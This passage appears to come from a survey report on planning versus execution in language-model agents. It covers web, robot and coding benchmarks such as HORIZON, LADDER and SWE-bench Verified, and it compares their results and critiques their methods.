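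The scores also depend on how well gpt-5-nano judged the results. When the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 41 of 50 on subgoals and 43 of 50 on whole tasks. If the judge was wrong about 14% of all tasks, always in the same direction, the true success rate could be as low as 22% or as high as 50%.

Two other small models did worse with the human plans. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. gpt-5-nano judged all three models, including itself, so it may have favoured its own work. The experiment tested only small models that read each page as text, so it provides little evidence about larger models or those that can see the screen.

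### Plans in ordinary language and plans in PDDL

Aghzal and colleagues also had the models write their own plans, either in ordinary language or in the *Planning Domain Definition Language*, or PDDL. Researchers in automated planning use this notation to define each action by its preconditions and effects. The action "login", for instance, might require that the login page is open and the user is not logged in, and its effect is that the user is logged in. A plan for finding the cheapest red T-shirt would be:

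1. (search "red t-shirt")
2. (filter_by_price "low")
3. (select_top_result)

A language model compared these plans with the human ones by matching their subgoals. The first four rows of the table show what happened to each human subgoal, and the last row shows the share of model-generated subgoals that matched no human subgoal. All figures are percentages for gpt-5-nano.

| | Ordinary language | PDDL | Ordinary language, after replanning | PDDL, after replanning |
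|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly | 60.6 | 67.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
| Matched in part | 5.7 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Split into several | 29.5 | 22.7 | 33.8 | 19.6 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| Model subgoals with no match | 29.4 | 15.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 |

The most common fault in the first plans was too much detail, and they rarely left anything out. The ordinary-language plan for finding a men's winter coat on clearance had eight steps and told the executor to click on particular categories and filters before the model had any information about whether the site had them. PDDL plans were shorter, averaging 4.39 subgoals and 8.89 actions, compared with 5.51 and 11.94 for plans in ordinary language. The executor carried out the PDDL plans almost as well as the human plans.

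This doesn't show that formal planning helped, because no planning program searched for the PDDL plans. The language model wrote each plan first and then defined its actions, with instructions to make the definitions consistent with the plan. A check of the preconditions would therefore find nothing wrong, even if the website worked differently from the definitions. The benefit more likely came from the short, general commands that the notation encourages. The definitions may also have affected the scores, because they gave the verifier a written statement of what each subgoal should achieve.

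### How the web executor failed

The Six Flags task shows a typical failure. In the run with a PDDL plan, the executor had to select Great Escape as the park. It searched Google, clicked on a page of deals for a different park, Great Adventure, and then went to a list of the company's parks. It tried to choose Great Escape from a menu and got an error. It then opened the menu and tried again, with the same result. After a third failed attempt, the verifier correctly reported that the executor had not selected the park.

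Across all of gpt-5-nano's runs, 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of failures the model repeated the same action more than three times. Some mistakes came from misreading the page. When one subgoal was to filter for the Safety department, the executor clicked a "Safety" button that led to a page about the company's safety practices.

The kinds of mistakes the model made depended partly on how it had to express its actions. When it wrote out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because the target didn't exist. When it chose from a numbered list of possible actions, only 2% were invalid, but Aghzal and colleagues found that it tended to choose arbitrarily when unsure. A third version, which also let the model search Google or go directly to a web address, had 3% invalid actions. The model used these options when it got stuck, but 32%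 of the addresses it tried led nowhere, and 16.7% of its actions took place outside the right website. The prompt for this version required the model to start each run with a Google search or a direct address, which may have caused some of this wandering.

After a failure, the model got one chance to replan, either keeping the completed part of the plan or starting over. Aghzal and colleagues report that gpt-5-nano completed a substantially larger share of subgoals and tasks with replanning, while Gemini gained very little. The new plans resembled the human ones less than the original plans had, probably because the model had seen how the site worked. The rise in missing subgoals for PDDL may be partly an artefact of the prompt, which told the model to leave out completed steps when it kept part of the old plan. Replanning also gave the executor a second attempt, and the comparison doesn't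 show how much a second attempt with the old plan would have achieved.

### A study that found mostly planning errors

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, reached a different conclusion with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site, for example, takes eight, from the search to the checkout. Actions that an agent wastes don't add to the length.

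The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting extra steps that could not be skipped, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by combining several tasks into one request. The tasks covered websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. For websites and operating systems, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a first run, so that later failures would come from the added length. But a model may fail a task it has solved before, so length may not account for the whole decline.

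Success fell sharply in all four areas. The GPT model completed 92.6% of the shortest robot tasks, but 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the three longer lengths. If it had completed each subtask 92.6% of the time, its success rate would have fallen to 40.7% after about twelve subtasks. The scene contained only three cubes, so the second-shortest tasks are unlikely to have been that long. The longer tasks must have been harder for the model in some way beyond giving it more chances to fail.

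The full collection has 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, of which 1,995 failed. A language model read the record of each failure and assigned it to one of seven categories:

- **Environment:** the surroundings change or behave unexpectedly, or the agent does not notice a change.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong subgoals or the wrong action.
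- **History error accumulation:** later steps build on an earlier mistake.
- **Memory limitation:** information the agent needs has dropped out of its input.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the information is still there, but the agent ignores it.
- **False assumption:** the agent treats a guess as a fact.

To test these labels, two experts independently classified 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.61 means the experts disagreed on about 9 of the 40 runs. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84, so it could reproduce one person's reading of the records, but another expert might have read many of them differently.

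| Area | Runs that succeeded | Failed runs | Planning errors, as a share of failures | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating systems | 40.3% | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 53 | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 78 | 94.9% | |

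Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their totals support the claim that planning errors were common, but they are broken down by area and model, not by task length, so they can't show that the mix of failures changes as tasks grow. The evidence on memory also differs greatly between the models, with memory limitations accounting for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures and only 2.2% of Claude's.

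Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Planning errors make up 51% of all failures when calculated from the shares for the four areas, weighted by number of failures, but 57% when calculated the same way from the shares for the two models. The paper also attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions combined, but its figures for the individual models are 20.8% and 6.6%, and no average of those can be as high as 27.5%. One caption repeats the paper's run counts and success rates but names two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The broad pattern may still hold, but small differences between the shares aren't reliable.

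Wang and colleagues also argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, partly because the gap between the two models they tested narrowed on long tasks. But two models that both fail almost every time will have similar scores, even if their abilities differ. The study also didn't compare models of different sizes from the same family. Sinha and colleagues did, and found that larger models carried out more steps before failing.

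### What counts as a planning error

The conflict comes partly from different definitions. HORIZON's planning category covers both bad subgoals, such as steps in the wrong order, and wrong actions taken under a suitable plan, such as a faulty shell command or an incorrect motor instruction. The second kind would be an execution error in both of the studies with given plans. The table applies the two definitions to examples from all three papers.

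| Failure | Example from | If the plan is separate from its execution | In HORIZON |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a number wrongly to its running total | Sinha and colleagues | Execution | Planning |
| An agent clicks "Safety" instead of filtering for the Safety department | Aghzal and colleagues | Execution | Planning |
| An agent that has to show all customers opens the customer list, then clicks "Export" | Wang and colleagues | Execution | Planning |
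| A robot reaches for a second cube while still holding the first | Wang and colleagues | Planning | Planning |
| An agent that has to report several statistics about high schools writes a database query for only one | Wang and colleagues | Planning | Planning |

The published shares don't separate the two parts of the category, so nobody can calculate from them how many of the 1,995 failures came from bad subgoals. Conversely, when Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning, they included plans that had become too long or illogical after earlier mistakes, which HORIZON would probably count as planning errors.

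In the robot tests, the model received the positions of the cubes and wrote a complete list of movements, which the simulator then carried out. The model never had to respond to a dropped cube or a failed grasp. With this design, almost every failure that could be traced to the model was bound to be a planning error, so the 94.9% figure can't show whether planning or execution is harder.

The website results are harder to dismiss because the agents there both planned and carried out the steps. If bad plans had caused all of the 74.9% of failures labelled as planning errors, and correct plans would have made all those runs succeed, the success rate would have risen from 24.1% to about 81%. Aghzal and colleagues found a success rate of 36.4% with correct plans. Their tasks were different and their model was smaller, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many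 of HORIZON's planning errors were wrong actions, or that many of those runs would have failed later for another reason even with a correct plan.

That second possibility biases any study that assigns each failure to a single cause. Suppose a planner writes a correct plan 60% of the time, and an executor completes 60% of the correct plans. Out of 100 runs, 40 fail because of a bad plan, 24 fail during execution and 36 succeed. Someone who labels the first serious mistake in each record will attribute 40 of the 64 failures, or 62.5%, to planning. Someone who supplies correct plans will find that 40% of runs still fail, and may call execution the bottleneck. Yet either a perfect planner or a perfect executor alone would raise success to 60%, and more failures are attributed to planning in the records only because it comes first.

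HORIZON's published examples mark the first point from which a run did not recover, so they probably have this bias. The bias may also explain why history error accumulation made up just 0.1% of failures on operating systems and none elsewhere, although Sinha and colleagues found signs of repeated mistakes in many agent records. A reviewer who labels the original mistake does not count the ones that follow from it.

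To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run the same long tasks with the model's own plan and with a given plan, and repeat both with a much more reliable executor. None of the three studies did this. The robot experiments with given subgoals don't settle it either, because the weaker part differed between systems.

Some failures don't fit well under either planning or execution. In one of HORIZON's web runs, the user wanted the agent to add a laundry detergent to a wish list and report the total of the latest cancelled order. The agent added the detergent, opened the list of orders and read the correct total, $365.42. It then decided it still had to add a detergent and went back to search for one. The request named both subgoals and the agent completed them, but it lost track of what it had done. The models that could look up and add numbers almost perfectly had a similar problem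 when they had to keep a running total.

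## Checking that a step is done, retrying and revising the plan

The web agent that searched again for a detergent it had already added had no reliable record that the subgoal was finished. After a planner issues a subgoal, a system has to decide when to check the result, how to judge it, and whether to move on, try again or change the plan. Most studies compare complete systems, so they can't show how much each of these decisions matters. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, comes closer to showing this because it changes only one or two of the decisions at a time and keeps the tasks and the robot's learned policy the same.

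The benchmark has 145 simulated tasks that need 1 to 10 subgoals. Each subgoal is to pick up one object and put it somewhere. To make longer tasks, the researchers usually kept the scene and added subgoals to an existing task, so that "put the carrot on the plate" became "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". A scripted program completed every subgoal in every layout, so all the tasks were physically possible. Each system ran 2,024 episodes, and the simulator checked every subgoal.

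### Six ways to run the same policy

In six of the ten systems, the executor is a vision-language-action model similar to those in Hi Robot. It keeps moving until it receives a new instruction and gives no signal when it has finished, so the system needs a way to decide when to send the next subgoal. The table shows how each of the six systems decides this and the share of episodes it completed across all task lengths.

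| System | What the policy receives | When the system looks | How it judges | If the subgoal isn't done | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | The whole request | Never | No check | Nothing | 11.0% |
| Timer | One subgoal at a time | After a fixed interval | No check | Moves on | 18.4% |
| Gripper signal | One subgoal at a time | When the gripper has closed and reopened | No check | Moves on | 21.7% |
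| Gripper signal and verifier | One subgoal at a time | As above, or after a long wait | A model looks at camera images | Retries | 25.0% |
| VoLo | One subgoal at a time | At fixed intervals | A model looks at camera images | Rewrites the remaining plan | 25.3% |
| Privileged version | The true subgoals, one at a time | At every step | The simulator's own data | Retries | 29.6% |

Sending subgoals one at a time with only a timer produced the largest gain, about 7 points. The gripper signal added about 3 points, and the verifier with retries about 3 more. The timer's interval was the median time that the privileged version needed for a subgoal, so about half of all successful attempts would have taken longer than the timer allowed.

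VoLo, a separate system, can rewrite its remaining subgoals up to three times. It did no better than the version that only retried, although it made about twice as many model calls in the largest group of tasks. This is unsurprising if the original plan was already right, because a new plan would mostly repeat it. But VoLo also looked at different times than the retry-only version did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

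### Success falls faster than independent steps predict

The success rates below combine the three groups of tasks in *LADDER*. The last column shows what the version with a verifier would achieve if every subgoal independently had the same 80.2% chance of success as a one-subgoal task.

| Subgoals | Policy alone | With subgoals and a visual verifier | Privileged version | Prediction for independent steps |
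|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 58.4% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 36.0% | 42.9% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 19.9% | 26.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 11.1% | 33.2% |

The policy alone does slightly better on tasks with one subgoal, where there is nothing to decompose, but its performance collapses with two. Breaking the task into subgoals slows this decline, but the version with a verifier still completes only 8.3% of five-subgoal tasks, not the predicted 33%. An 8.3% completion rate would result if each subgoal succeeded about 61% of the time.

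Changes in the mix of tasks could explain some of this. In every one-subgoal task, the robot has to put one object in one place. Longer tasks include moving objects through an intermediate stop, returning them to an earlier place, sorting identical objects and leaving some objects alone. The three groups of tasks also make up different shares of the tasks at each length.

A set of 20 tasks from one group, SimplerEnv-Long, avoids both problems. In each task the robot has to put objects on a single plate or towel, and there are two tasks for every length from 1 to 10 subgoals. The version with a verifier completed 89.6% of the one-subgoal tasks. If each subgoal succeeded independently at that rate, the average over the ten lengths would be 57%, but it was 26.9%. So the kind of task can't explain most of the shortfall. The objects may still matter, because the one-subgoal tasks use only a carrot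 and a spoon, while longer ones add eggplants and more clutter.

The verifier's mistakes can't be the main cause either, since the privileged version made none and still completed only 11.1% of five-subgoal tasks. The robot sometimes gets stuck on an object, but that isn't a sufficient explanation, because it runs the same risk in a one-subgoal task. A subgoal must be harder within a long task than alone for success to fall this far below the prediction.

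Several things may contribute to the drop, though *LADDER* doesn't measure how much each one does. The robot has to reach around more objects, and it starts later subgoals from whatever position the earlier ones left it in. It can also undo its own work. With the verifier, 4% to 8% of subgoals, depending on the group of tasks, failed because the robot completed them and then picked the object up again, knocked it off or let it slide away.

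More time would probably not help much. Successful episodes of the learned-policy systems used less than half of their allotted time on average, and half of the failed episodes completed no subgoal after the first 28% of theirs. The robot often spent the rest moving aimlessly around the object it was trying to reach.

### What the verifier gets wrong

The verifier is Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model that can read images. It is instructed to count the objects of the named kind that are in the right place, excluding any still in the gripper, because a yes-or-no question would be ambiguous with three carrots on the table. When a bin hides its contents, the model is instructed to assume the object is inside if it can't see it elsewhere or in the gripper.

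The researchers compared 23,145 of these judgements with the simulator's data. When the verifier reported a subgoal as done, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it recognised only 61.8% of the subgoals that were done. In a separate test on 562 recorded scenes, the same model accepted 3.4% of unfinished subgoals as done and missed 40.6% of finished ones.

The verifier in the earlier retry calculation accepted many failures but never rejected a success. In *LADDER*, the more common mistake is to miss a success, which mainly wastes time. For example, the robot keeps trying to place a carrot that is already on the plate, and may pick the carrot up again. In one group of tasks, 4.4% of subgoals were never issued because the system was still working on one it had already finished.

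OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was less cautious. In the recorded scenes, it missed only 27.2% of finished subgoals but accepted 13.6% of unfinished ones. Whether this is better depends on the consequences of each mistake. If the system never returns to a subgoal it has marked as done, accepting an unfinished one makes the whole task fail, while rejecting a finished one still leaves a chance to complete the task.

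The two systems without a verifier always moved on to the next subgoal, and they left 32.6% and 43.4% of all subgoals unfinished and never returned to them. Adding a verifier reduced this to 3.4%, but overall success rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%. The verifier detected most of the failures, but the policy often couldn't repair them.

On the RoboLab-Long tasks, the verifier didn't improve the success rate, which was 25.6% with it and 28.1% without, a difference within the margin of error. On these tasks, the version without a verifier restarted its list after reaching the end, so it came back to missed objects without detecting which ones it had missed. It also sometimes picked up objects that were already in place.

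Checking subgoals individually can also miss a broken rule. In tasks that required a particular order, the robot completed every subgoal but in the wrong order in 32.3% of the failed episodes. For example, it might have put both the banana and the orange in the bin but started with the wrong one.

### A given plan and a better executor

*LADDER* also tested ten models on planning and on tracking a scene, without running a robot. The best two split 93.1% of requests into exactly the right subgoals. In tracking, the best model correctly judged every subgoal as finished or unfinished in 70.8% of scenes. Tracking had the stricter standard, since one wrong answer about ten objects counted as a failure.

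Splitting the requests was also easy, because most of them named every object and destination and the model only had to separate the items in a list. Even an open model with 8 billion parameters got 91.0% right. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that these models can find subgoals the request doesn't mention.

The robot results still help with the dispute over planning and execution because they come close to the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. True subgoals and perfect checks together raised the success rate from 25.0% to 29.6%. PSP-Agent, a system the researchers built, kept Gemini 3.7 Flash as the planner but replaced the learned policy with programmed commands for picking, placing and pushing, and its success rate was 40.1%. On these tasks, changing the executor helped more than true subgoals and perfect checks combined.

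However, the executor was not the only thing that changed. In simulation, PSP-Agent received exact depth measurements, which the learned policy did not use. Its prompt also mentions a fault the researchers had seen on a two-subgoal task in SimplerEnv, so they had adjusted the prompt using tasks like the ones in the test. PSP-Agent also made mistakes when checking its own work, and lost 16.2% of subgoals by marking them as done too early.

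Three of the systems also ran on real robots, where software estimated depth from camera images. The table gives the share of episodes they completed.

| Robot and task length | Episodes per system | Policy alone | With a visual verifier | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, 1 subgoal | 24 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 100% |
| WidowX, 2–3 subgoals | 84 | 1.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
| Franka, 2–5 subgoals | 36 | 5.6% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

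The three systems rank in the same order as in simulation, and PSP-Agent's advantage doesn't depend on exact depth data. The Franka comparison is less reliable. On the five-object task, PSP-Agent had nearly twice as much time as the others and completed 3 of 12 episodes. In an earlier run on that task, it completed none. The researchers left out the earlier results and didn't record why they repeated the test. Counting the first run instead would lower PSP-Agent's Franka score from 75% to 67%.

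### Choosing only the next movement

The most successful system in the benchmark doesn't write a list of subgoals. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, describe GPT-Policy, which connects a general-purpose model to a robot through a few simple commands. It repeats these steps:

1. The model receives the request, the latest camera images, the robot's position, a history of what has happened and the result of the last command.
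2. It chooses one command, such as moving the gripper to a given point or opening it.
3. Control software calculates the movement and rejects it if the arm can't reach the target accurately enough.
4. The robot moves and reports its new position and any errors, which go back to the model.

The same model therefore decides, through its choice of command, whether a movement worked, whether to repeat it and what to do next. It also decides when to declare the task finished. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this declaration from physical success, since the model can declare a task complete when it isn't.

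On *LADDER*, GPT-Policy completed 62.0% of episodes. Its success rate was 89.6% at one subgoal, 51.9% at five and 39.0% at ten. This roughly matches the decline expected if each step succeeded independently 89.6% of the time, which would give 58% at five and 33% at ten. The systems with a learned policy declined much more steeply.

This comparison can't show that written subgoals are unnecessary, because GPT-Policy differed from the learned-policy systems in at least three other ways. It used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, instead of Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also moved the arm with programmed commands and had the simulator's exact depth data.

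PSP-Agent had the depth data and programmed movements too, so these can't explain the 22-point gap between it and GPT-Policy. They don't guarantee success either. CaP-X, which has Gemini write a Python program from similar commands, completed 25.0%. TiPToP, which passes the goals to a conventional motion planner, completed 9.4%, largely because its planner found no plan for about half of the subgoals. Nobody ran GPT-Policy with Gemini or PSP-Agent with GPT-6 Astra, so it's unclear how much of the gap between them comes from the model and how much from choosing one movement at a time.

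GPT-6 Astra's advantage probably doesn't come from better lists of subgoals. In the tests without a robot, it scored below Gemini both at splitting requests (91.7% against 93.1%) and at tracking scenes (53.2% against 70.8%). It may be better at judging where to move the gripper, which those tests didn't measure. It may also have worked out subgoals in its reasoning without writing them down, but the study has no record of its decisions that could show this.

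GPT-Policy's largest lead was on tasks where each object had to be moved to an intermediate place before its final one. It completed 71.7% of these episodes, while PSP-Agent completed 24.3%. An image of the current scene doesn't show whether, for example, a carrot has already been on a plate, so a running history may help here.

It costs much more, up to $4.02 in model calls per episode, compared with about $0.13 for PSP-Agent and $0.05 for the learned policy with a verifier. The simulator also stopped the clock while a system was computing, so slow decisions carried no penalty. On a real robot, Cheng and colleagues report an average of 35 decisions and 8.1 minutes for a task that involved moving a lemon to a pink plate. The simulated WidowX robot had 20 seconds of movement per subgoal.

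In those real-robot trials, GPT-Policy failed all three attempts to pick up a towel and all three to pick up a notebook when it had only the request. After it received a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures show that a capable model doesn't always find a workable way to grasp an object on its own.

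### Adding a missing step or returning to the parent goal

The robot requests usually named everything that had to happen, but computer tasks often have prerequisites that the user never mentions, such as logging in before sending a payment. An agent blocked by a missing prerequisite has to add a subgoal, since trying different versions of the blocked action won't help. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of current goals to ReAct, which alternates written thoughts with actions.

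The record is a *stack*, a list where the system adds and removes items only at the top. The user's request stays at the bottom, and the goal the agent is working on is at the top. When a goal becomes active, and after a failure or an important change, the language model judges whether that goal still serves the request and whether the agent can pursue it now. Its answer changes the stack according to fixed rules:

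- If the goal is complete, the system removes it and returns to the goal below, called its *parent*.
- If the goal is useful but something is missing, the system puts the missing prerequisite on top, and the agent works on that.
- If the goal doesn't serve the request, the system drops it and returns to the parent to look for another way.
- If the goal is useful and ready, or the model isn't sure, the agent goes ahead.

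After two failures in a row on one goal, the system calls the model again to diagnose the cause. It adds any missing prerequisite to the stack and retries if the error was temporary. If the model judges that the decomposition was wrong or the path is hopeless, the system returns to the parent goal.

In the locked-door example, the parent goal is to reach the second room and the active goal is to go through the door. If the agent knows of a key, getting it becomes a new goal on top of these. If there is no key, the agent drops the goal of going through the door and can choose the corridor instead. This gives a language model an explicit way to do what older hierarchical planners did when an abstract plan could not be worked out in detail. Unlike those planners, the agent has already acted, so returning to a parent goal changes the plan but doesn't undo what the agent has done.

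Liu and colleagues describe a task in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps that an agent operates by writing code. The agent had to settle a shared dinner through Venmo, a payment service, by requesting money for a taxi and paying someone for the food. Its first search for a contact failed because it hadn't logged in. ReAct alternated between unauthorised requests and badly formatted logins until it ran out of steps, and passed 1 of the task's 10 tests. With the stack, the model judged the goal useful but blocked, so it added logging in as a subgoal. The agent then made the request and the payment, and passed all 10 tests.

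They compared the method with ReAct on three benchmarks: AppWorld's harder set of 417 tasks, ALFWorld's 134 household tasks, and ScienceWorld's 211 simulated school experiments.

| Model | AppWorld, harder set: ReAct / with stack | ALFWorld: ReAct / with stack | ScienceWorld: ReAct / with stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% / 30.7% | 81.3% / 87.3% | 33.2% / 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% / 31.7% | 85.1% / 94.8% | 50.7% / 57.4% |
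| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% / 60.0% | 84.3% / 94.8% | 57.8% / 71.6% |

The success rate rose in every case. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the small Qwen model gained 22 points, while GPT-4o gained 1.4 points, or six tasks. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results don't show how much the stack would help a model that already recovers well from errors.

Qwen's large gain doesn't depend on using both kinds of check. Qwen completed 28.1% of the harder AppWorld tasks without the checks before an action, and 28.5% without the diagnosis after repeated failures. Either check can add a missing login, which may be enough for many of these tasks. The prompt also included a strong hint, an instruction to look specifically for a missing login when considering the whole request.

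On the easier AppWorld tasks, using a goal stack with only one of the two checks was worse than having no stack. GPT-4o completed 39.3% of the tasks without the diagnosis, compared with 48.8% for plain ReAct, which has no stack, and 50.0% with both checks. Liu and colleagues suggest that when the model wrongly judges a goal to be useful and ready, the agent without diagnosis keeps working on it.

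Adding a prerequisite was much more common than returning to a parent. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the system added at least one prerequisite in 65% to 94% of episodes, depending on the model, and returned to a parent in 8% to 27%. On the easier tasks, the system returned to a parent less often with all three models.

The extra checks also use more tokens. For Qwen on the harder AppWorld tasks, average tokens per episode doubled from about 223,000 to 449,000. Tokens per solved task still fell, from about 2.6 million to 1.5 million, because the agent solved many more tasks. On ScienceWorld, tokens per solved task rose from about 201,000 to 343,000. The comparison didn't give ReAct the same number of tokens, which it could have used for a second complete attempt, for example, so it doesn't show that the stack is the best use of the extra tokens.

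In another Venmo task, the agent had to request $13 from Stacy. An agent that reflected on its progress in free text sent her $13 instead. The agent with the stack made the correct request, but if it had sent the money, returning to the parent goal wouldn't have undone the payment. The same model also carries out the actions and checks them, so it may repeat a misunderstanding in the check.

### Teaching the planner what its executor can do

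The goal stack deals with an unsuitable subgoal during the task, but a planner can also learn beforehand which subgoals its executor can reach. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tested this in TextCraft, a text version of the crafting system in the video game Minecraft. To make a birch trapdoor, for example, a player has to collect logs, turn them into planks and turn the planks into the trapdoor.

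The method uses a large language model only once, before training begins:

1. The language model reads 50 example runs and writes two short programs. One splits a run into subgoals, and the other checks whether the player has reached a subgoal.
2. A small neural network, the executor, learns to imitate the actions in the example runs. It then practises reaching subgoals in a simulation.
3. Another small network, the planner, learns to imitate the subgoals and then practises proposing its own. After each proposal, the trained executor tries to reach the subgoal in the simulation. If it doesn't succeed within a set number of steps, the state stays as it was and the planner proposes again.
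4. The planner learns only from runs that end with the requested item, and runs with fewer subgoals count for more.

The planner gets no reward for a subgoal that sounds sensible but that this executor can't reach. Unlike SayCan's value function, this training changes the planner itself and takes the whole sequence of subgoals into account.

The trained system made the requested item in 56% of games. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, ADaPT, which splits a step after the executor fails at it, succeeded in 52% of games with GPT-3.5 and 58% with GPT-4o. The small networks averaged 3.0 seconds per game, compared with 164.4 for ADaPT with GPT-3.5. But they had trained on nearly 500,000 example runs of this one game, while ADaPT used general models without that training. The comparison shows that a small specialised system can be fast and competitive, but not that it plans better in general.

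With subgoals based on human-written rules, the trained planner succeeded 58% of the time. When the executor instead had to follow a fixed list of the same kind of subgoals, taken from successful runs, the success rate fell to 24%, slightly below the 28% for a network trained to pursue the final item without subgoals. Every subgoal on the fixed list was achievable in principle, but the system couldn't choose another one when the executor failed.

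Wrong subgoals lowered success even more. Lu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with other names, so that the planner might ask for an item the recipe didn't need. Success fell to 9%, below what this executor achieved with no subgoals. Vague subgoals, which named the right items but not the quantities, caused a smaller drop and could still help the executor compared with having none.

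The executor failed most often when its inventory looked unlike those in its training, usually because it had carried out earlier subgoals badly and collected the wrong items or too many of them. A robot arm may fail for the same reason when it starts its fourth subgoal on a table it has already disturbed. That would help explain why the success rates in *LADDER* fell faster than they would if each step's success were independent of the others. In TextCraft, the planner could practise working around such failures because a program can simulate the inventory and check it exactly. To practise the same way, a planner for a kitchen robot would need a simulator that reproduces the robot's clumsy grasps, or many real attempts.

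## Whether coding agents follow their plans, and whether plans help

Experiments on plans are easier with software than with robots, because a program can restore the original files after each attempt and test the result automatically. Researchers can give the same agent the same task many times and change only the plan. Four studies from 2026 used such comparisons to test whether agents follow their plans and whether having a plan helps.

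### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

Three of the four studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports, called issues, from open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 after human reviewers checked the tasks. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, and has to change the code to solve the issue. The issue counts as solved if the changed code passes tests that the agent can't see.

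The benchmark's tasks are fairly short. According to the difficulty labels listed in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), 455 of the 500 fixes take an hour of work or less, and only three take more than four hours. Results on this benchmark therefore provide little evidence about projects that last for days.

In February 2026 OpenAI itself advised against using the benchmark, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. High scores may therefore come partly from memory, and some failures may be due to faulty tests.

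Comparisons of one model under different plans are more reliable than absolute scores, because the faulty tests affect every version of the agent. Memorization is a more serious problem for these comparisons. A model that remembers the fix doesn't need to locate or reproduce the bug, so a plan that tells it to do both may look useless.

### Scoring an agent against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software. Its standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

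1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant files.
2. **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. **Patch:** change the code.
4. **Validation:** test the change.

The harness's developers wrote this plan, and nothing forces the model to follow it. To measure how closely the model follows the plan, a program labels each action with a phase. A new test counts as reproduction if the agent hasn't yet edited the code, and as validation if it has. Running the project's existing tests is outside the standard plan. On a sample of 320 actions, the program's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people.

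The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once. *Order* is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of planned and unplanned phases, so one kind of unplanned activity lowers it to 4/5 for a four-phase plan.

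In one run that failed to solve its issue, the agent wrote tests first and started reading the code only at step 5. Navigation, reproduction, patch and validation first appeared at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The last three are in the right sequence, so order is 3/4 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91. In another failed run, the agent read some files, edited one and submitted the result. Coverage and order are both 1/2, which gives 0.63, so an agent can skip half the plan, including all testing, and still get a score that looks respectable.

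### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues tested four models with the standard plan and seven variations. The table leaves out DeepSeek-R1 because it often wrote its commands as plain text, which the harness couldn't execute. This happened on 349 of 497 issues when the plan had no reproduction phase, and on 413 when it had an extra summary phase. The model's low scores in those settings are therefore a poor measure of whether plans help.

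| Change to the standard plan | What the agents did | Effect on issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept the four phases, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly read files and edited them | Fell for all three, most for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs | Fell for all three |
| Validation removed | Agents still validated some patches | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
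| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first, Devstral-small after reading files | Fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | Little change | Little change |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Fell somewhat for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, rose from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3 |
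| Plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more, the others about as before | Rose for all three |
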